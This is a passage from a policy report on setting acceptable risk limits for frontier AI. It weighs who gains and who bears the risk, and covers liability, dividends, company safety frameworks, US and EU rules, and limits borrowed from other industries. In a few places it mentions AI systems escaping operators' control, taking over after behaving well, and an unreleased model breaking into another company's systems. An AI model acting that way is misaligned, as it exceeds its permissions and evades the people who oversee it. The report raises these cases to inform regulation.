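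Other studies found no effect or the opposite effect. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) found that offering Nevadans annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition. Their willingness to accept the repository depended instead on how serious they thought the risk was, especially to future generations, and how far they trusted the Department of Energy. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022), a randomised experiment, found that economic incentives made people more willing to take their share of the waste.

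A sense of fairness may win more acceptance than money. Switzerland has since chosen a site in Stadel, near Zurich, and The Swiss Times' *68 percent of those affected accept deep geological repository in Stadel ZH* (2024) reports a survey that found majority acceptance in the region. The survey did not test the effect of payment, but according to gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 84 percent of Swiss people surveyed thought it only fair to store Swiss waste in Switzerland. People who have used nuclear electricity for decades have already benefited from the power that produced the waste, while people who don't use AI have had no such benefit from a new model.

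### Paying after the harm

Full compensation leaves an injured person only as well off as they were before the injury, so liability doesn't make anyone a beneficiary. But it can raise the developer's share of the loss, which lowers the risk the developer will accept.

A company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion causes a disaster that costs $5 trillion. It goes bankrupt and the victims get at most a tenth of what they are owed. The company would have lost just as much in a $500 billion disaster, so legal liability gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. After human extinction there would be no court, no company and no victims to pay.

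In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes collecting the money earlier, while the company still has it, by having courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose an AI agent escapes its operators' control and does $50 million of damage. If one such escape in 10,000 would instead do $10 trillion of damage that nobody could pay for, the expected unpaid harm is $1 billion per escape. The court would charge the company that $1 billion as well as the $50 million.

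This would give companies a reason to prevent catastrophes even though they could never pay for one. But American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The ratio in this example is 20. A court would also have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure. The proposal works only if near misses come first and have the same causes as the catastrophe. If an AI system behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, there would be no earlier near miss to sue over.

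American law takes almost the opposite approach to nuclear accidents. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry insurance but caps their liability. Each plant buys its own policy, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, the operators of all large reactors share the next part of the bill. In 2024 these two layers of coverage came to roughly $16 billion. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion.

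The industry pays nothing for damage above the cap unless Congress decides otherwise. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the cap ensures quick compensation but does not limit the harm. They still see a use for such caps in AI, as a reward that could persuade companies to have their safety practices certified. The public would benefit only if certification reduced the risk by more than the cap increased it. The shared layer may be better to copy, because a company that has to help pay for its rivals' accidents has a reason to care how they operate.

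Weil would also require AI companies to carry insurance, so that victims could collect more than a company owns. An insurer may inspect the company and charge more for dangerous practices, which would make the company more careful before anything goes wrong. But to set a premium, the insurer needs to know roughly how often disasters happen and how much they cost. If a disaster happens once in 200 years on average and costs $40 billion, the expected cost is $200 million a year.

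*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that insurers lack even a list of the disasters frontier AI could cause, so they don't know which events to assign probabilities to. It suggests learning from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, an event that has never happened. It specified the street corner, the wind speed and the weight of explosive.

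For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write equally detailed disaster scenarios and that independent underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Both teams would repeat the process as they thought of new dangers. In the paper's mathematical model, this gives better estimates than relying on past disasters alone, and it can calm excessive fears, because a vague worry may look less likely once someone has to write down each step. The estimates would still be limited by what the teams could imagine. They would also help regulators more than they would help victims of the worst events, since no insurer could pay out after extinction.

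### What would a dividend buy?

The proposed $1,000 dividend is a good test of whether payment can justify more risk, because it would let every American gain a little from AI. The plant's neighbours accepted a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death for $100, which values a life at $10 million. The table applies the same rate to larger and smaller payments. The last column uses 40 years of payments as the gain in the threshold formula and $10 million as the loss.

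| Payment each year | Yearly risk it makes up for | One-off risk it makes up for, if paid for 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| $43 | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 26 |

The lower rows are too generous, because people usually want more than ten times the money to take ten times the risk.

A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is already the most that Britain's HSE would normally allow to be imposed on the public. The risks people discuss for AI are often much larger. At the same rate, compensating people for a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction would take $100,000 a year each. For Americans alone, that is about $34 trillion a year, roughly what their whole economy produces.

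The Sanders fund would start with shares in companies that are already valuable, so most of the dividend would arrive whether or not they released another model. The 1 in 10,000 figure is therefore too high, because it is based on the whole dividend and not just the part a new model would add. If a new model raised the companies' value by a tenth, it would add $100 to each person's dividend and justify an extra risk of only 1 in 100,000 a year.

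A poor person may accept more risk for the same money. Someone who would take the neighbours' risk for $5 instead of $100 would accept a risk of about 1 in 12,000 a year for $43. A worldwide dividend could therefore get a great many people to agree for little money, but mainly because they are poor, and their lives are worth no less than anyone else's.

Payments are also easy to misuse when a rule sorts people by whether they benefit at all. The Dutch table permits ten times as much individual risk for people with "some benefit" as for people with "no benefit". A dividend of $1 a year would arguably give everyone some benefit, but it makes up for a yearly risk of only 1 in 10 million, so a regulator who counts dividends as a benefit should consider how large they are.

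Paying people may make them accept a risk without reducing it. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe still has that chance after the cheques go out, but voters who have come to rely on the money may be less willing to restrict the company that sends it. The government could become less willing too. Kimball warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (2026) that a public stake would give the government a reason to make sure that AI companies never fail. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want such a fund partly to protect themselves against regulation.

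Supporters of public ownership think it could improve control instead. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, accuse its critics of overlooking the "civic dividends". Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that would hurt Americans. That could lower the risk itself and would give the public some say over it, which a cheque does not. The effect would depend on who sat on the commission and whether they would vote to delay a dangerous model when the delay also cut everyone's dividend.

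## Do current AI safety rules take account of who benefits?

AI companies write most of the rules that govern which of their frontier models people are exposed to. There are also a European code, laws in two American states and a voluntary federal review. For each of these, we can ask whether a model's benefits affect the decision, whose benefits count, and who decides. For a medicine, the FDA decides, and it counts the benefits to patients.

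### The companies' own policies

Anthropic's approach is the closest to the FDA's. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must explain whether "corresponding benefits to the world" justify the risks of its models.

Counting the whole world is fairer than counting only customers, because it includes people who never use AI. But Hansson's polluting factory also did more good than harm in total. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to show how the benefits are divided between users and non-users, or between rich and poor countries, so a model could pass even if most of the people at risk gained very little.

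Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now makes narrower promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their safeguards, and delay if necessary.

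If one of those rivals can't make the case, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. A farmer who never uses AI is therefore promised the most protection when Anthropic is far ahead or all its rivals are careful, even though the farmer's stake in AI doesn't change.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also takes benefits into account. It allows weaker security for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, if Google judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Anyone can run a model whose weights are public, so some of the benefit would reach people who couldn't afford to pay Google. Outsiders would also bear some of the risk, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

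Google also judges that, for models that could greatly help hackers, very high security is probably not worth "the resulting costs to innovation". It doesn't specify who would lose out if innovation slowed. A patient could get a cure later, or an investor's shares could be worth less, and these losses matter very differently to someone whose bank account a hacker empties.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of its most dangerous models, but it lets OpenAI loosen its requirements in response to competitors. Before the update, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, according to Fortune (2025). Afterwards, it was willing to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would have to announce any such loosening,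 judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

This framework may not last much longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it after one of its unreleased models broke into another AI company's systems. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described unfinished rules that would require a structured argument about risk before a major training run could continue.

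### What governments ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It concerns systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm, such as to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Each company writes its own criteria for deciding whether such a risk is acceptable, usually based on what a model can do. It must justify the criteria, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code doesn't set the acceptable level of risk or require the company to weigh benefits.

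A company can therefore follow the required steps and still set a poor limit. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a template for company policies based mainly on the Code, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety policy. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

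The 50-death figure determines which harms a company must plan for, not how many people it may kill. An AI accident that killed 40 people would fall outside these duties, but the victims' families could still sue. The law doesn't permit an accident that kills 60 people either, but it doesn't specify what probability of one would be too high. The Dutch formula for floods, by contrast, gives a permitted probability for each number of deaths.

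New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people. Courts often judge reasonableness by the test Fletcher described, so the ban would probably have taken account of the total benefits, but not who received them. Legislators then agreed with the governor to make the act more like California's, and removed the ban. Both states' laws now let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Congress may override these laws. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, describes a draft federal bill that would temporarily block some state AI laws.

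*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, created a voluntary review of AI models that covers only their hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests to decide which models are dangerous enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing, so nobody has to show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

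Benefits did influence the order. Just Security reports that in May Trump pulled an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. The benefit that influenced the order was America's lead over China. A hospital in Kenya has no share in that lead but is exposed to the same hackers.

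For some Americans, however, the order does reduce the mismatch. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A hospital that might lose its records to an AI-assisted attack could then use the same kind of model to find its weak points before attackers do. This is better than a dividend in one way, because the benefit also lowers the risk.

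The public can't check how the review works in practice. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government had already used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down for weeks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that outsiders don't know what made Fable too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

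On 29 September, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. But the accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The auditor assesses whether the controls work, so it could approve them all without asking whether the remaining risk is fair to people who gain nothing.

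| Rule | Do benefits count? | Whose benefits? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Yes | The world's, as a total | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
| Google's framework | Yes, in some decisions | Not specified | An internal body that the framework doesn't name |
| OpenAI's framework | Not in the basic test for safeguards | – | The company's leaders, advised by senior staff and overseen by a board committee |
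| EU Code | Only if the company includes them | The company chooses | The company, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not required | – | The company |
| June 2026 order | In its aims, but not in a test for release | Mainly America's | The government decides which models are covered, and developers decide whether to take part |

### How marginal risk can hide a mismatch

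Marginal risk is the risk a new AI model adds compared with a chosen baseline. The choice of baseline matters, and Google uses two. To define which abilities are dangerous, it compares a model that could be misused with a world without generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may compare the model with those its rivals already offer. If the rival models are as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

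Suppose two companies each sell a model, and either one alone would give a terrorist enough help to make the same weapon. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use the other, so each company can truthfully claim that its own model adds no risk. The two marginal risks add up to zero, but the public still faces a danger that would disappear if both companies withdrew their models.

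Marginal comparisons can also let risk build up through increases that each look small. If each new model is allowed to add a tenth to the existing risk, the risk could be nearly ten times as high after 24 releases. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

The comparison usefully shows what difference one company makes. If the company's restraint would protect nobody, blocking its model only deprives its customers of something useful. But the comparison doesn't show how much danger the public should have to face. A regulator with power over every company can consider that question.

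A company that uses this argument should apply it to benefits too. If rivals already sell equally good models, another one adds little benefit. It might bring users $2 billion of extra value while earning its owner $10 billion, most of it from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival. Comparing risks alone would not show that the company gains much more than the public.

Anthropic's policy deals with part of the problem. When Anthropic argues that a model adds little to the total risk, and the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain how its models compare with its rivals' and the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms,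 even if it adds little to the total.

California's law goes further in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source isn't an AI model of the same general kind. A company can therefore discount the risk of its model giving out a dangerous recipe that is in a chemistry textbook, but not one that is available only from a rival's chatbot.

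### Who sets the limit?

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining a risk tolerance, which the researchers think should state both the probability and the severity of harm. Companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

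The scores predate the 2026 policies and reflect what companies wrote down, not how well they keep their promises. But the newer policies still use similar language. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and Google wants to bring risk to "an acceptable level".

A company that doesn't state how much risk it will tolerate still has a limit, implied by the safeguards it chooses. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders then find it hard to tell whether the company has loosened that limit. People who gain little from AI also can't compare the limit with the risk they would accept themselves.

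Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that elected bodies should set limits on acceptable risk, and that AI developers have taken over the task. They cite Chauncey Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. They also claim that limits for hazards such as nuclear power came largely from broad democratic deliberation. This overstates the contrast with AI, since the radiation limits come from unelected specialists at the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). But the ICRP doesn't sell reactors, and its limits bind people only when governments adopt them, whereas an AI company sets its own limit and may profit from a loose one.

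Companies may also set standards together. Mascellino reports that the six companies in the September accord agreed to meet regularly to work out common AI safety standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and legislators could then tighten them.

Common standards could remove the worry that a careful company will just fall behind careless ones, but they would not change how companies share in the gains and losses. If every company would accept 22 times as much risk as society would, like the one in the earlier example, a standard that suits them all could still be far too loose for society. People who expect to gain little from AI therefore have good reason to want a say in setting the standard.

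### Should safety rules count benefits at all?

Existing risk management standards differ on whether they consider benefits as well as harms. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare two of them in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so it covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI because the main aim is to protect people. Another problem with ISO 31000 is that a company's objectives usually include its own profits, so the opportunities it counts may do nothing for a stranger who bears the risk.

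A rule that leaves out benefits is simpler and harder to game. Just Security argues that hacking ability is fairly easy to test, because testers can check whether a model exploits a real software flaw. No comparable test shows how many diseases a model will help cure. The developer knows most about its model but has an incentive to be optimistic about the benefits, as Bayer was about the health benefits of more uniform chickens. It could also count the same hoped-for cure as a benefit of each new model until someone finds the cure.

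But a rule that ignores benefits will block some models that people would be glad to have. A limit strict enough to stop a model that writes advertisements will also stop an equally risky one that designs medicines. Loosening the limit to allow the second model would also allow the first, exposing everyone to danger for the sake of advertisements. A ban may also hurt the people it protects. While Fable was unavailable, attackers couldn't use it, but neither could a hospital that wanted to check its software for flaws.

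Even if a rule leaves out benefits, whoever judges what counts as "acceptable" will probably have the model's uses and profits in mind. It may be better for a regulator to count benefits openly, but only those that reach the people at risk and go beyond what existing models already provide. Someone other than the developer could make the estimates. They would be rough, especially for cures that don't exist yet, but a developer that wanted credit for a cure would at least have to show who was likely to receive it.

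## How far should a tolerance borrowed from another hazard move for AI?

A regulator who has decided whose benefits to count must still set a limit on the risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed limits in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and shipping, and found three ways of setting them: looking at the risks people already take, weighing costs against benefits, and copying another industry or country. Most regulators seem to have copied. A regulator who copies a limit for AI also copies a judgement about who was at risk and what they gained, and may have to correct for it.

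### Which numbers are people borrowing?

Koessler and colleagues list several figures that regulators use for other hazards, but don't propose one for AI. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators use the same two figures as the HSE for the public's annual risk of death, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Many other regulators also limit one person's risk to 1 in a million a year.

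Limits on large accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, while "some benefit" and "no benefit" in the Dutch table differ by only a factor of ten.

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan, 2025), which compares four industries, also gives limits on reactor accidents. American operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the French limit is 1 in 100,000. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses the aviation limit as its example, converting it to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flight. It recommends that AI developers justify any significant departure from other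 industries' norms. A developer who copied the aviation limit would then have nothing to justify, even if most of the people at risk gained far less from AI than a passenger gains from flying.

Hardly anyone has named a limit for AI. Scott Aaronson is an exception, with a total of 2 percent for the whole of AI development. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) draws no explicit red lines but recommends principles such as wide safety margins. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's policy specifies a size of harm, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but not how likely that harm may be. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. People still look to other industries for a limit. In October 2026, a former OpenAI employee called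 for safety measures on a par with those in aviation and nuclear power (AFPBB News, *AIリスクに警鐘、航空業界や原子力発電所級の管理訴え オープンAI元社員*, 2026).

The borrowed figures are easy to misuse because they measure different things. One AI system that ran all year with a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe per hour would have a yearly chance of about 1 in 114,000. A million copies of it would cause about nine catastrophes a year. The reactor figures are for damage to the core, which may kill nobody. Limits on individual risk are the easiest to carry over, because they already give the yearly chance that a given person dies.

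### Adjusting a limit once

Shipping regulators have already adjusted a borrowed risk limit for benefit. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators calculated the ratio of deaths to benefits in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to ships, using companies' revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out most of what free users gain and most of the value of a scientific discovery. Revenue is also a total that doesn't show how the benefit is divided, so a company that doubled its revenue from advertisements could claim that people who never see them should tolerate twice the risk.

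A better procedure would compare groups of people. The following is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Identify the people whom the original limit protects.
2. Work out what they gain from the activity.
3. Find the least-favoured large group that the AI system puts at risk, and work out what it gains.
4. Tighten or loosen the limit once, for the difference between the two groups.

The group in step 3 must be large so that a handful of people can't veto everything. How large is a matter of judgement, but the nearly four billion people who lack the basics needed to use AI would surely qualify. As before, their gain includes discounted future benefits, such as medicines, but excludes anything existing models already provide.

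The table applies the procedure to six groups. Its figure for people under flight paths comes from a limit for rocket launches, the nearest equivalent in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a collection of safety limits posted on an online forum.

| People the limit protects | Limit | What they gain | Change for people who gain nothing from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients taking a drug | No fixed number | The treatment | No number to change, so the no-harm test for bystanders is a better model |
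| Airline passengers | 1 in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure | The journey | Tighten, with care |
| People under flight paths | 1 in a million per rocket launch | Little or nothing | None |
| Nuclear workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | A wage | Tighten |
| Nuclear neighbours | 1 in 10,000 a year at most | Some share in the power supply, perhaps a job | Little or none |
| Dutch flood residents | 1 in 100,000 a year | Life in a prosperous delta | Tighten by up to ten times |

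A regulator should be careful when borrowing the limit for airline passengers, because it is already very strict. The limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour covers one type of failure, and European guidance on the matching rule assumes that there are about 100 types. Someone who flies 20 hours a year would then have about a 2 in a million chance of dying from one of them each year. Dividing that by 100 would give a limit 50 times stricter than the one Dutch regulators set for people who live beside a factory and gain nothing from it. The aviation limit is probably so strict because engineers can meet it at a price passengers will pay. A regulator should therefore stop tightening a limit to account for who benefits once it is as strict as the limits for people who gain nothing.

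### From drivers and factory neighbours to AI

The Dutch method puts the risks to drivers, people living in flood-prone areas and people living near factories on one scale, so it is a convenient test of the procedure. TU Delft doesn't apply the method to AI, and all the AI figures below are this report's own calculations.

Suppose a regulator starts with driving, for which β is 1 and the limit is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. If the least-favoured large group gets some benefit from an AI model, β falls to 0.1 and the limit to 1 in 100,000. If the group gets nothing, β falls to 0.01 and the limit to 1 in a million. The first tenfold cut also reflects the change from a risk people partly choose to one others impose on them, so only the second can be due to benefit alone.

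Another regulator might start with chemical plants, where the limit for nearby homes is 1 in a million. That limit already protects people who gain nothing and have no choice. If the regulator multiplied it by 0.01 because non-users gain nothing from AI, the result would be 1 in 100 million, and the regulator would have counted the mismatch between who gains and who bears the risk twice. The regulator should therefore leave the limit unchanged. Both regulators then arrive at 1 in a million, as they should, because they are protecting people in the same position.

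Two limits with the same value can need different adjustments for AI. The Dutch limit for drivers and the British upper limit for the public are both 1 in 10,000 a year. For people who gain nothing from AI, the Dutch limit becomes 1 in a million, but the British limit hardly changes because it already applies to people who have a risk imposed on them for society's sake. The procedure can't resolve this difference, because British and Dutch regulators made different judgements about similar people. The gap is smaller in practice, since British companies must usually do more than meet the upper limit.

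Double counting can also make a limit too loose. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should always count benefits when they set a limit. They think that guidance against considering benefits above a limit refers to the later step of applying it. The limit for drivers already allows for a direct benefit, so a company that borrows it shouldn't then ask to exceed it because its customers find the model useful.

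### Applying the Dutch formulas to extinction

The individual limit is simple to apply to human extinction because everyone would die, so each person's yearly risk equals the yearly probability of extinction. A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year allows a risk of about 0.1 percent over a century, and 1 in a million allows about 0.01 percent.

The Dutch rule for societal risk gives much stranger results when scaled to the world. For the whole country, it caps the expected number of deaths a year plus three standard deviations (k = 3) at 100β. The Netherlands had about 15 million people when engineers developed the rule, and the world now has about 8 billion, or 533 times as many. Scaling the cap in proportion to population gives about 53,300β.

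For an event with yearly probability p that kills all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths and the standard deviation are

E(N) = 8 × 10⁹ × p and σ(N) = 8 × 10⁹ × √(p(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, E(N) is negligible beside σ(N), and 1 − p is almost exactly 1. The rule then becomes

3 × 8 × 10⁹ × √p ≤ 53,300β,

and solving for p gives

p ≤ 5 × 10⁻¹² × β².

The table compares this with the individual limit, and with a societal rule that counts only expected deaths (k = 0).

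| β | Individual limit | Societal limit with k = 0 | Societal limit with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The limit in the last column scales with the square of β, so going from direct benefit to no benefit makes it 10,000 times stricter. The individual limit becomes only 100 times stricter.

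Even the loosest limit in the last column is one extinction per 200 billion years, which is more than ten times the age of the universe. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so their natural extinction rate already exceeds this limit. Almost all the strictness comes from the penalty for variation, which does not depend on who benefits. At β = 1, this penalty makes the limit more than a million times lower than it is with k = 0.

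The penalty also ranks risks oddly at this scale. With β = 1, the rule would permit an activity that reliably killed 50,000 people around the world every year, but forbid a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 billion, for which the expected toll is less than one death every ten years. The formula leaves out later generations, so they aren't the reason it is so strict about extinction, though some people will think the ranking is correct because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

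Dutch engineers derived the rule from statistics on accidents that nearly everyone in the country survives, and these results apply it far outside that range. Another Dutch rule, the guideline for a single chemical plant, has the same problem. It allows a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills one person, and the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths. For 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 2 × 10⁻²³, some 30 million times stricter than the lowest figure in the table. For extinction, the individual limits are a more sensible starting point. A regulator who wants a lower limit for the sake of future people should argue for that directly.

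### Can anyone measure the risk this finely?

Experts from the AI, nuclear and aviation industries discussed borrowed limits at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's account of the discussion, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, includes the warning "Beware the analogy". Frontier models are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and people can use the models for almost anything. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

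That is a good reason to start the discussion, but nuclear engineers could at least test how often a pump or valve failed and combine the results. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which surveys five other industries, describes practical risk modelling for AI as fragmented.

The chance that AI will cause extinction is very uncertain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put AI's contribution to the risk of extinction, or something close to it, at about 3 percentage points by 2100, or roughly 1 in 2,500 a year. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is about 10 percentage points, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun's is below 0.01 percent. The highest of these estimates is at least 1,000 times the lowest, while the limits for drivers and for people who gain nothing differ by a factor of 100.

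Adjusting for who benefits can therefore change the verdict only for people whose estimates of the risk from AI fall between the strictest limit and the drivers' limit. Between now and 2100, the drivers' limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow a total risk of about 0.7 percent, and the strictest limit, 1 in a million a year, about 0.007 percent. Anyone who agrees with Ord or the Metaculus forecasters will find that AI exceeds even the drivers' limit, so they can conclude that the risk is too high without an argument about fairness. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.001 percent will find that AI meets every limit.

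A regulator can still use a limit that nobody can check directly. Koessler and colleagues suggest using it to decide which abilities in a model should trigger extra safeguards, since testers can measure abilities more reliably than risks. Suppose a man-made pandemic would kill 1 in 100 people. Each person's risk is then a hundredth of the chance of a pandemic, so an individual limit of 1 in a million a year allows one pandemic in 10,000 years. If ten groups each try to start one every year, each attempt may have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, or 1 in 1,000 under the drivers' limit. Experts could then judge which abilities in a model would push the chance above the chosen level.

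Those judgements would be rough, and a company could bias them in its own favour. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers could compare the limit with the upper end of the range of estimates. If the best estimate is 1 in 2 million but the range extends to 1 in 20,000, the model would meet the limit on the best estimate but exceed it at the upper end. This allowance for uncertainty is separate from the adjustment for who benefits, so a regulator can make both without double counting.

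### What would a stricter limit cost?

TU Delft points out that safety rules can be too strict as well as too lenient. It estimates that living with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 shortens life by about 11 days on average, and living with a risk of 1 in a million shortens it by about one day. Tightening the limit from the first to the second would therefore add about ten days to the average life.

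Across 8 billion people, the same change would prevent at most 72,000 expected deaths a year. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If the stricter limit delayed a vaccine that would prevent an eighth of those deaths, it would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented for as long as the delay lasted. The people harmed most by the delay would be among those the limit was meant to protect.

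This is a serious objection to tightening a limit automatically, but step 3 of the procedure accounts for it. A model likely to produce the vaccine would bring a real benefit to the least-favoured large group, which could justify the looser limit of 1 in 100,000. A model that wrote advertisements would stay at 1 in a million. The developer would bear the burden of proof.

The objection is also much weaker when the risk is high. At the level implied by the Metaculus forecast, AI causes about 3.2 million expected deaths a year. Cutting that risk to 1 in 10,000 would prevent 2.4 million of them, four times as many as malaria causes. To outweigh that benefit, the delay would have to deprive the world of far more than one vaccine. Bostrom's models can justify risks this high because they assume a treatment that adds centuries to people's lives. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, by contrast, argues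 that no looming threat makes superintelligence our only hope, and that we should therefore tolerate considerably less risk from it than from a skyscraper collapsing.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, agree that regulators should consider the benefits people lose when a company holds back a model. But because these benefits are diffuse and hard to predict, they recommend concentrating on harm until researchers can measure benefits better. That would work for a limit built from scratch, but a borrowed limit already reflects a judgement about benefits. A regulator who borrows one without considering AI's benefits in effect assumes that the people at risk from AI gain as much as drivers, or as little as factory neighbours, depending on where the limit came from.

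### One limit or several?

Who benefits from an AI model can depend on how it is used. The same model might help a doctor with a diagnosis, entertain a teenager, and help a thief break into the records of a hospital that has never bought any AI. One risk limit for all these uses will be too strict for some people or too loose for others.

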